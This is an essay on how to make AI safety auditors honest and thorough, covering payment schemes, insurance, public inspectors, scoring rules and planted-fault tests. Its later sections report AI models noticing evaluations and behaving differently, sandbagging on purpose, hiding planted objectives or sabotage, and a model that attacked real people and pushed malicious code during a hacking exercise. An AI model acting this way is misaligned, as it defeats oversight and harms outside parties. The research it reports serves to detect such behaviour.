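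Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and cost. He also notes that Hadfield and Clark's regulators could fine a client, while Fathom's verifiers can penalize one only by refusing or withdrawing a certificate, which loses them the customer.

In the example, reporting the fault would cost the auditor $18 million, while losing its licence would cost it $54 million. The threat of losing the licence would therefore make the auditor report the fault only if the government had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting that it had stayed silent. If the other two developers also left an auditor with a reputation for strictness, the government would have to be certain of detecting it. Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch auditors easily because competition depends on it, but easy switching also lets a developer punish an auditor for reporting honestly.

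Measuring outcomes won't catch many lenient verifiers if the outcome is a rare catastrophe. A verifier that wrongly passed ten models, each with a 1% chance of disaster, would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record. The government would have to judge the verifier's methods instead, as the experts in the bioweapons example do. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this defeats the purpose, because a government with enough expertise to second-guess verifiers would need them much less.

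Hadfield and Clark answer that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies, and that rival regulators would have a reason to report one another's cheating. The first point is persuasive for AI in hiring or banking but hardly applies to the most advanced models, where there could be more regulators than developers. Hadfield and Clark also concede that the design cannot work if a government lacks the will to police the market, and cite the credit rating agencies as a warning.

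### What should a verifier be paid for?

Even a verifier that reports everything it finds may choose not to look hard, because thorough work costs more. A government could subsidise thorough audits, but it may be unable to tell which ones are thorough. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well.

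The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the auditors' rewards. Each auditor chooses to be thorough or superficial. In the main example, a thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a superficial one never does. Without a subsidy, a thorough auditor earns 1 unit less than a superficial one.

Companies see which kind of auditor they face, then compete to be first to market with a new AI capability. Skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of disaster. If the auditor catches a company skipping this work, the company has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is thorough.

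Bova considers three ways to pay auditors. A flat payment goes to everyone. A bounty goes only to auditors that catch an unsafe company. Under the third scheme, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2 units, the model's formulas give these profits, with the thorough auditor's first in each pair:

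| What companies do | Flat payment | Bounty | Payment with clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

The flat payment has no effect, because superficial auditors get it too. The bounty fails too, because its effect would not last. Raising it above 1.67 would make thorough audits profitable while companies were always unsafe, but companies would then behave safely when auditors were thorough, leaving no violations to catch. Auditors would return to superficial work, and companies would start cutting corners again.

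The clawback works where the auditor's choice matters most, when companies are safe only under scrutiny. A thorough auditor deters its clients and keeps the payment, while a superficial one lets unsafe companies through and loses it. If thorough work costs *k* more and a superficial auditor catches a company with probability *q*, the payment *g* must satisfy

*g* > *k*/(1 − *q*²).

If *k* is 1 and *q* is 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If superficial auditors caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because those auditors would sometimes keep it.

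In the model, auditors and companies occasionally look at a peer and are more likely to copy it the more it earns, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. Over the long run, bounties leave the market stuck with superficial auditors and unsafe companies. Clawbacks make thorough auditing common, but not universal. If companies become safe whatever the auditor does, superficial auditors earn more than thorough ones, auditing becomes less thorough and unsafe behaviour returns. Adding bounties to the clawback scheme can also undermine it, and thorough auditing collapsed when bounties made up 20% of the rewards.

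In the example, a bounty would reward the auditor for reporting the broken safeguard. Bova's objection concerns the auditor's earlier decision to buy tools. An auditor that relied on bounties for its income might never have bought the ones that found the fault.

The model assumes that companies can tell a thorough auditor from a superficial one and that the government can require every company to have an auditor. It also assumes that the government will discover what auditors miss, which is a strong assumption because a fault may never cause an accident. The model excludes both collusion and shopping for an auditor, so it can be used to work out how to pay for effort, but not to show that a clawback would stop an auditor from hiding a fault to please a client.

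### A common fund for auditors

The simplest way to stop a client from buying leniency is to take away its control over the auditor's fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, which is similar to the average audit fee for large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Assessors would move to another developer after a set period.

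The fund would replace three customers with one, so auditors would have to please whoever controls it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money. If contributions stay voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can stop paying. If three developers contributed equally, losing one would cut the fund by a third. An auditor that got all its work from the fund would then lose $18 million, the same amount it would lose if a client dismissed it. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

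If a levy pays for audits and a lottery assigns the auditors, the developer in the example can no longer take business away from its auditor. A candid report then costs the auditor nothing, and potential victims gain. The developer still loses, because it faces a $200 million delay instead of a $50 million risk. So it has good reason to delay access to its records, challenge the auditor's competence or offer a job to one of the auditor's staff.

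Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition meant to make auditors innovate. If good and bad auditors have the same chance of work, neither gains by inventing a better test. A fund could reduce this problem by giving auditors with better records better odds in the lottery, without letting developers influence the draw. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the fund, which would need enough expertise to recognise good work.

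A fund that lacked repeat checks like those in Gujarat would resemble Bova's flat payment, giving auditors no reason to be lenient but little reason to be thorough. Brundage and colleagues consider levies and regulator-run pools promising but do not yet recommend any payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

Weil would give the auditor's job to insurers, because they lose money when they misjudge risk. He proposes that developers carry liability insurance, which pays people whom their systems harm. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays more in claims, while one that overestimates it loses the client to a rival. The insurer could hire the same experts a verifier would, keep checking on the developer throughout the policy, and refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a fault.

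Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they had to pay when bad wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the buyers are usually the people the products could hurt. For harm to people other than the buyer, he prefers the example of American car insurers, which fund a safety institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

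An insurer that hired the auditor in the example would want to know about the fault. On a $15 billion policy, a 1% chance of disaster costs the insurer $150 million on average, so a candid report is very valuable to it. But the insurer could respond by raising the premium instead of insisting on a repair. The developer will choose the repair only if releasing the model unrepaired would cost it more than $200 million. For that to happen, the insurer and the developer must together be able to pay more than $20 billion, and the developer can pay only $5 billion. With a $5 billion policy, the developer would pay an extra $50 million in premium, accept $50 million of risk itself and release the model on time.

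The size of the compulsory policy therefore determines how much it improves safety, and no policy could be large enough to cover the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no pool of private capital could cover a similar loss from AI. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no more financial stake than a paid auditor in how much larger it gets. For these risks, Weil wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of any risk the premium does not cover.

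He also suggests making every leading developer pay part of the damage that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. In the example, if each of the other two developers would owe $5 billion after a disaster, their rival's release costs each of them $50 million on average. The auditor's other clients would then have reason to want it to be strict.

Another problem is that insurers normally price a risk from past losses, and they have little claims data for AI. Weil replies that the industry insured satellites before any had failed and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can also charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate, which gives developers a reason to be open.

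But a developer would still shop around. Suppose three insurers honestly put the annual chance of disaster at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. To break even on $15 billion of cover, they would have to charge $75 million, $150 million and $300 million a year, and the developer would buy from the most optimistic. This is rating shopping again, except that the insurer loses money if it is wrong. In ordinary insurance, an insurer that underestimates the risk soon faces frequent claims and learns to charge more. But if the true risk of disaster is 1% a year, an optimistic insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

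Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI, and less with the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Weil's best counterargument is that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also guard against catastrophes. This is probably true of precautions against stolen models and runaway agents. But a safeguard against the use of AI for weapons research may not reduce ordinary claims, so an insurer would have less reason to examine it.

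### Inspectors who work for the government

An auditor employed by the state has no client to lose. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used nine existing audit systems to work out when governments should conduct audits themselves. The fields audited included aircraft, medical software, company accounts and radio equipment, and all but one of the systems were American.

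Their method for choosing an auditor has three steps. The first is to judge how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor appointed by one. The second step is to identify who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. The third is to match the audit to a suitable auditor. For example, public bodies were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private parties did most of the auditing for radio equipment.

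For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to misuse it. Private auditors under public oversight could examine company governance, most security arrangements and results on standard tests. Public bodies would probably examine the broken safeguard in the example.

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of people for such inspections. They scaled the staffing of other regulators to the American AI industry, estimated at $25 billion in 2024. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these rough first estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. The American federal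 centre's budget of $10 million a year would pay for about 50 people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Governments also find it hard to move staff quickly when the number of models rises.

Political pressure may be harder to fix than a small budget. Hadfield and Clark list the usual ways companies influence regulators, including lobbying, campaign money, shared professional networks and control of information. In the example, an inspector loses no income by reporting honestly, but the developer can complain to the inspector's superiors about a $200 million delay. If the superiors overrule the inspector, there is a 99% chance that no disaster will occur to show they were wrong.

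Aviation is one of the most closely supervised industries in the study by Stein and colleagues, yet Hadfield and Clark describe the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as badly underfunded and inadequate. Stein and colleagues assumed that a system works if it suits the conditions of its industry, and did not measure whether it worked well. Their cases are therefore better evidence of what governments do than of what governments should do.

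Public inspectors could also be too strict. In Bova's model, a government inspectorate with the same detection rate as thorough auditors deters more unsafe behaviour, but it slows companies down even where the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed. Private auditors slow companies less in these cases because they stop investing in thorough work where it no longer pays. However, this drawback of public inspectors stops mattering once AI can do enough harm to outsiders, and catastrophic risk is the main reason people propose them.

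Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that private audits alone are not enough, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X (*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*). His plan competes with the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, but a government could combine the two by having public inspectors run the most sensitive tests and private firms run the rest.

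### A body that inspects the auditors

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but have a nonprofit like the PCAOB inspect them. The nonprofit could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and could pay more than the civil service to attract experts. Its inspectors might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, which would be closer to a Gujarat back-check than reviewing the first auditor's files would be.

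Many of the oversight body's board seats would go to people from outside both AI and auditing, to protect it from the industries it oversees. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the body. Its funding would come from several sources.

Inspection alone gives the auditor in the example little reason to report honestly. Suppose the body repeats one audit in ten and always finds what the first auditor hid. Silence then costs the auditor $5.4 million on average, still far less than the $18 million it loses by being candid. A fine would have to be $126 million to close the gap, and the auditor earns only $6 million a year. An auditor facing such a fine might refuse the job, especially if it feared that inspectors would treat an honest mistake as a lie.

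The same one-in-ten inspection is much more effective if the developer cannot dismiss the auditor. The auditor then loses nothing by reporting candidly, so the $5.4 million threat only has to outweigh any bribe the developer might offer. A public body that appoints auditors and another that repeats some of their work would therefore achieve more together than either alone. Evidence on the real PCAOB suggests that inspection changes auditors' behaviour even where companies choose and pay them, but the typical accounting firm has many more than three clients and so depends less on each one.

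Brundage and colleagues also worry about lawsuits. A developer angry about an unfavorable report might sue the auditor, as might the victims of an accident, and auditors usually have far less money than developers. This risk could lead auditors to avoid the riskiest models, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors that act in good faith and follow best practice, but narrow enough that victims can still hold someone responsible.

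An inspecting body needs legislation and may take years to build. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want customers, investors and insurers to press for better audits, and they want philanthropists and others to fund public reports on audit quality. That pressure is weaker than the power to withdraw accreditation, but it doesn't require legislation.

### Too few developers and too few auditors

Hadfield and Clark doubt that competition between private regulators could survive if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be able to lose some without collapsing. The FRONTIER Act would create a very small market. Amuse on X reports that the Act would require developers to retain a licensed verifier only if they have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

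Licensing verifiers in many countries, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, would help in a field with many companies, such as facial recognition. It would help less with the most advanced models, because the same few developers would be the customers everywhere. Bova also found that clawbacks worked less well with about ten AI companies than with 50.

Ordinary independence rules are hard to apply in a market with few clients. According to Brundage and colleagues, rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If all its clients paid equal fees, a firm would need at least seven to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

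Qualified auditors are scarce as well. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI, and most of the private organisations covered one subject or method. Suppose a regulator has six licensed auditors, but only four can test for biological risks. One of the four sells consulting to the developer, another has just hired the developer's former head of safety, and a third has served the maximum term. Only one auditor is then eligible for the lottery, and the developer can work out which one.

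Rotation has the same problem. If three auditors take turns at three developers for three years each, every auditor returns to each company six years after leaving it. An auditor that expects to return has less to gain from exposing its predecessor, because the predecessor will later be able to expose it.

A shortage of approved verifiers can also hurt developers, because a new company might run out of money while waiting for one. Amuse on X credits the FRONTIER Act's sponsors with noticing this danger. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the market's capacity, independence and barriers to new auditors every year.

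A lead auditor can make the supply of experts go further by hiring specialists for part of an audit, so that each firm doesn't need its own biologists and security experts. Stein and colleagues propose dividing the work between public inspectors and private firms, which would reduce the number of private auditors who need access to the most sensitive material. But the inspectorate and the firms would recruit from the same few hundred people, and an inspectorate on the scale Stein and colleagues recommend could hire most of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting new auditors from universities, where many researchers already have the technical skills and graduate students could use the extra income.

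## How can accuracy be rewarded when the truth about a model is hard to observe?

A fund that hires auditors, or a body that inspects them, needs a way to tell which auditors were right. In Gujarat, repeat readings at the same chimneys provided one. AI safety has no equivalent measurement. But economists have designed payments that reward honest reports on uncertain questions, including some that nobody can ever settle, and AI researchers have begun to test auditors on models with planted faults.

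### Why an AI audit is harder to check than a chimney

The most serious failures are rare, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some may be too rare to show up in routine use. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, a model that performs a million such tasks a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

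Auditors also use different methods, so two honest ones may disagree. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an automated auditor look for behaviours they had planted in models. Using ordinary conversation, it identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17 of 64 attempts. When it could also read the results of Petri, a tool that stages conversations with a model, it succeeded in 41. But it succeeded less often with Petri's results when the planted behaviour was a hidden concern for animal welfare, falling from 60 successes to 37. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an automated auditor's results can also depend on the background material it receives.

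Finally, the developer may retrain the model or alter its safeguards before the second auditor arrives. This is the easiest problem to solve because the model the first auditor tested, unlike smoke from a chimney, can be preserved exactly, along with its safeguards and settings. A regulator could require every developer to keep such a copy.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can change its behaviour because it is being tested. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

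The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in those runs. Anthropic has looked for signs of that in the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

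*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a model broke the rules less often when the instructions mentioned a benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

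One precedent is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised the official laboratory test and ran the full pollution controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy after driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted 15 to 35 times that limit on the road.

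Repeating the laboratory test would have exposed nothing, even if the second tester was honest. An AI back-check that reruns the first auditor's test has the same weakness. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test exposes it 80% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test. Without recognition, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models recognised 96% of tests and always behaved well in them, a clean result would lower that chance only to 9.7%.

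The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because its engineers wrote their software to pass, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Recognising a test also doesn't always improve the result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings in a safety test and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10 to 37 percentage points.

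The results depended on the purpose the model attributed to the test. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. The tests only approximately matched real cases, but the study is a good reason not to correct every test score downwards. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking them.

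More realistic tests may help. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that repeatedly revising an automated auditor's messages made its tests more realistic and that models then mentioned less often that they were being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Models can also wrongly believe they are in a simulation. During an AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in reconstructions that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

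The closest equivalent to driving the car on the road is to examine the developer's records of how people actually use the model.

### Paying for honest probabilities

An auditor is rarely certain about a model. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, a good payment scheme gives it a reason to report 10% rather than zero. Payment schemes that do this are called proper scoring rules. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

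The auditor reports a probability *r*. Later, the outcome *x* turns out to be 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't. The auditor's loss is

(*r* − *x*)².

If the auditor believes that the probability is *p*, it expects a loss of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so an auditor minimizes its expected loss by reporting what it believes. An auditor that believes the probability is 0.1 expects a loss of 0.09 if it reports 0.1 and 0.10 if it reports zero.

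Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the loss were the distance between *r* and *x*, the same auditor would expect to lose 0.18 by saying 0.1 and only 0.10 by saying zero. Paying by rank, as in Gujarat, would also favor saying zero here, because nine times out of ten there is no fault, and an auditor that said zero would then rank above one that said 0.1.

The Brier score gives only a small reward for honesty, 0.01 in this example. In the earlier case of an auditor with three clients, each client's future business was worth $18 million, so a full point of Brier loss would have to cost the auditor $1.8 billion to outweigh the loss of one client. An honest auditor that said 10% and was unlucky would then owe 81% of that, almost $1.5 billion, and no auditor would take the job. If a lottery assigned auditors and the most a developer could offer was a favour worth $10,000, a full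 point would need to cost just over $1 million. A scoring rule is therefore much more practical when the developer doesn't choose the auditor.

Under the Brier score, an auditor that believes a fault has probability *p* but reports zero adds *p*² to its expected loss. An auditor that is 90% sure of a fault therefore expects to lose an extra 0.81 by denying it. The rule also rewards investigation. An auditor that knows only that 10% of models have the fault expects a loss of 0.09, while one that finds out for certain whether the model has it expects no loss. The Brier score is thus quite good at discouraging idleness and outright concealment, but poor at getting auditors to mention small doubts, which may be the most important part of an AI safety report.

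Other rules punish false reassurance more. The logarithmic score charges the auditor −ln *r* if there is a fault and −ln(1 − *r*) if there isn't, where *r* is the reported probability of a fault. An auditor who reports zero risks an infinite penalty, which no auditor could pay, so any real contract would have to cap it.

Scoring rules also need an answer to score against. Some answers arrive within months, such as whether outsiders find a way past a safeguard. For faults that seldom cause accidents, the regulator could pick one report in ten at random, commission a much deeper investigation, and multiply the auditor's reward or penalty by ten. Auditors could still fill their reports with easy questions or define "serious fault" so narrowly that hardly anything qualifies. The regulator should therefore write the questions itself.

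### Paying for reports when nobody knows the truth

If no deeper investigation is possible, an organiser can still compare auditors with one another. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, a method in which the organiser treats one auditor's report as a forecast of another's and pays the first auditor according to how good the forecast was.

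Suppose 30% of models have a serious weakness. A competent audit finds a problem in 80% of weak models and, wrongly, in 10% of sound ones. If auditor A finds a problem, there is a 64% chance that auditor B, working separately, finds one too. If A finds nothing, the chance is 16%. The organiser turns A's report into the corresponding forecast of B's report and uses the Brier score to compare that forecast with what B reports.

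When A has found a problem and believes B will be honest, A's expected loss is 0.23 if it reports the problem and 0.46 if it hides it. The reward for honesty is 23 times as large as in the Brier example, and nobody has to learn the truth about the model.

Unfortunately, both auditors can do better by agreeing never to report a problem. Each "no problem" report counts as a 16% forecast that the other auditor will report one. The other never does, so the loss is always 0.03, whereas honest auditors lose 0.16 on average. The auditors don't have to meet to arrange this, because an auditor that expects the other to say "no problem" minimizes its expected loss by saying the same.

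*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addresses this by comparing reports across several tasks. An auditor gains when its report matches another auditor's report on the same model, but loses when its report matches the other's report on a different model. Auditors that always report "no problem" match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. In the example, honest auditors agree 78% of the time on the same model and 57% of the time on different ones, so their net score is 0.21. But two auditors that secretly agreed to flag every model whose name began with a letter from A to M could score as much as 0.5.

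Peer prediction can also penalize the best auditor. If auditor A finds a subtle fault that only one auditor in ten would notice, it should expect auditor B to miss it, so A earns more by not reporting it.

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) treats minority findings better. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if most experts disagree with it. The formula is

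ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

using a geometric average. If 30% of experts report a fault and the average prediction was 20%, those who reported it score ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the other 70% had an average prediction of 80%, they score −0.13. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

This works because people treat their own findings as a clue to what others have found. An expert who has seen a fault expects more reports of it than an expert who hasn't. The low predictions from experts who haven't seen the fault pull down the average, so a real fault tends to be reported more often than predicted.

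The method is designed for large groups that share the same background beliefs, whereas a leading AI model may have only three or four qualified auditors. It is also vulnerable to collusion. If all the auditors report "no fault" and predict that everyone else will too, each scores zero. Honest groups also average zero in the version that gives both parts of the payment equal weight, so colluding auditors lose nothing and avoid the work of an audit. Both methods might help an organiser combine the views of many outside experts, but are a weak basis for paying a handful of auditors who know one another.

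### Testing auditors with planted faults

Another approach is to give auditors a model whose fault the examiner already knows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would rate highly. Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model, without being told about this hidden objective or how the model had learned it.

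Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though one team's failure is not much evidence.

Later tests show that audit results depend heavily on the fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the kind of audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor correctly cleared two harmless models and identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, though the researchers had not trained those three to hide.

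*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, run by AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging all five.

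If the test had included no harmless models, an auditor that flagged every model as harmful would have got full marks. Any accreditation test should therefore include harmless models and count false alarms as well as misses.

Human teams are expensive and can't retake a test once they know the answer, but automated auditors can take the same test repeatedly. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) reports that one such auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Ten behaviours are too few for a precise grade, since this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

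Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models and 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. Their basic automated auditor could make ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 35.5% of the time. Adding the best tool raised this to 58%. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped less than the best tools that only generated text from it. This seems to conflict with the result for human teams, but three of those teams also had the training data, which the automated auditor didn't have.

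The automated auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so newer models may do better. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compared nine models as auditors and found that the more capable ones were considerably better at identifying how someone had sabotaged a research project.

### Does skill at planted faults carry over to natural ones?

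Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly to misbehave can leave clear traces inside it. A fault that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false beliefs in models and found that an auditor could often uncover them by asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs. The question worked because the training documents used to plant the beliefs had described them as surprising. Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's game, has written that auditors can usually find planted goals that a model is aware of, but that current oversight may be "playing on easy-mode".

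A fault may be harder to find when someone hides it deliberately. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models, which were made to underperform on purpose, could be harder to detect than models that learn to do so by accident.

The planting method also changes the scores. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the models were trained. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al., 2026) also found that results depended strongly on training method. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) showed that planting a fault can damage a model's other abilities. One common tool for reading a model's internal workings was better at recovering the fault when the model was less damaged, so a planting method that damages the model can make a good tool look useless.

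Searching for real software bugs is a partial test of finding natural faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which AI models searched old code for 21 bugs that people had since discovered. Mythos 5 found 11 from the code alone. When the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to obey, it found 20.

That difference matters for planted-fault tests because auditors in these tests, unlike those in ordinary audits, know that there is probably something to find and roughly what kind of thing it is. When tests used real bugs instead, newer models had memorized most of those disclosed up to 2024, so their scores partly measured memory.

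Nobody has yet shown that auditors who do well on planted faults also find more natural ones. For now, an accreditation body could reasonably reject an auditor that keeps missing simple planted faults, but it should give a pass much less weight than a failure. It should also vary how it plants faults, because auditors will otherwise learn to spot the planting method instead of the fault.

An exam that the auditor knows about measures its skill but not its honesty, because there is no client to please. The auditor can also assign its best staff to the exam and its cheapest to ordinary work, much as Volkswagen's cars ran their full pollution controls only in the laboratory. To test honesty, a regulator would have to include a faulty model in a routine audit without telling the auditor, much as California secretly tested garages by sending them cars with planted faults. An auditor that hides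 faults to please clients would probably hide the planted fault too. However, the developer would have to cooperate, and it might warn an auditor it liked.

### Repeat audits by an independent team

A second audit rewards thoroughness and candour in the first. It works best if the new team has the same access, chooses its own methods and doesn't know the first team's conclusions. Otherwise the new team can save effort by agreeing with the first.

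A single disagreement between two auditors is weak evidence that either is dishonest. If both are honest and each has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them finds it. A regulator that punished every miss would therefore punish many honest auditors. A long record is better evidence. Over 20 such faults, an honest auditor would fail to report 8 on average, while one that suppressed half of what it found would fail to report 14. The chance that an honest auditor would fail to report 14 or more is below 1%. But with so few leading developers, 20 comparable faults could take years to accumulate.

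Comparing two audits can also indicate how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first finds 10 faults, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's faults. If it found the same share of all faults, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 14, which leaves about six undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both teams found mainly the easy faults, which is likely when they use similar tools.

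In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A rival has the expertise and a commercial reason to find faults. But both companies may be lenient if each expects the other to examine it next.

AISI and Anthropic each investigated the hacking incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, which might reflect improved training or greater awareness of tests. AISI and Anthropic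 disagreed about the reason, and their disagreement is more useful to a customer than either report alone.

Preparing for an outside check can expose a mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, then came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

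### Bounties for missed faults

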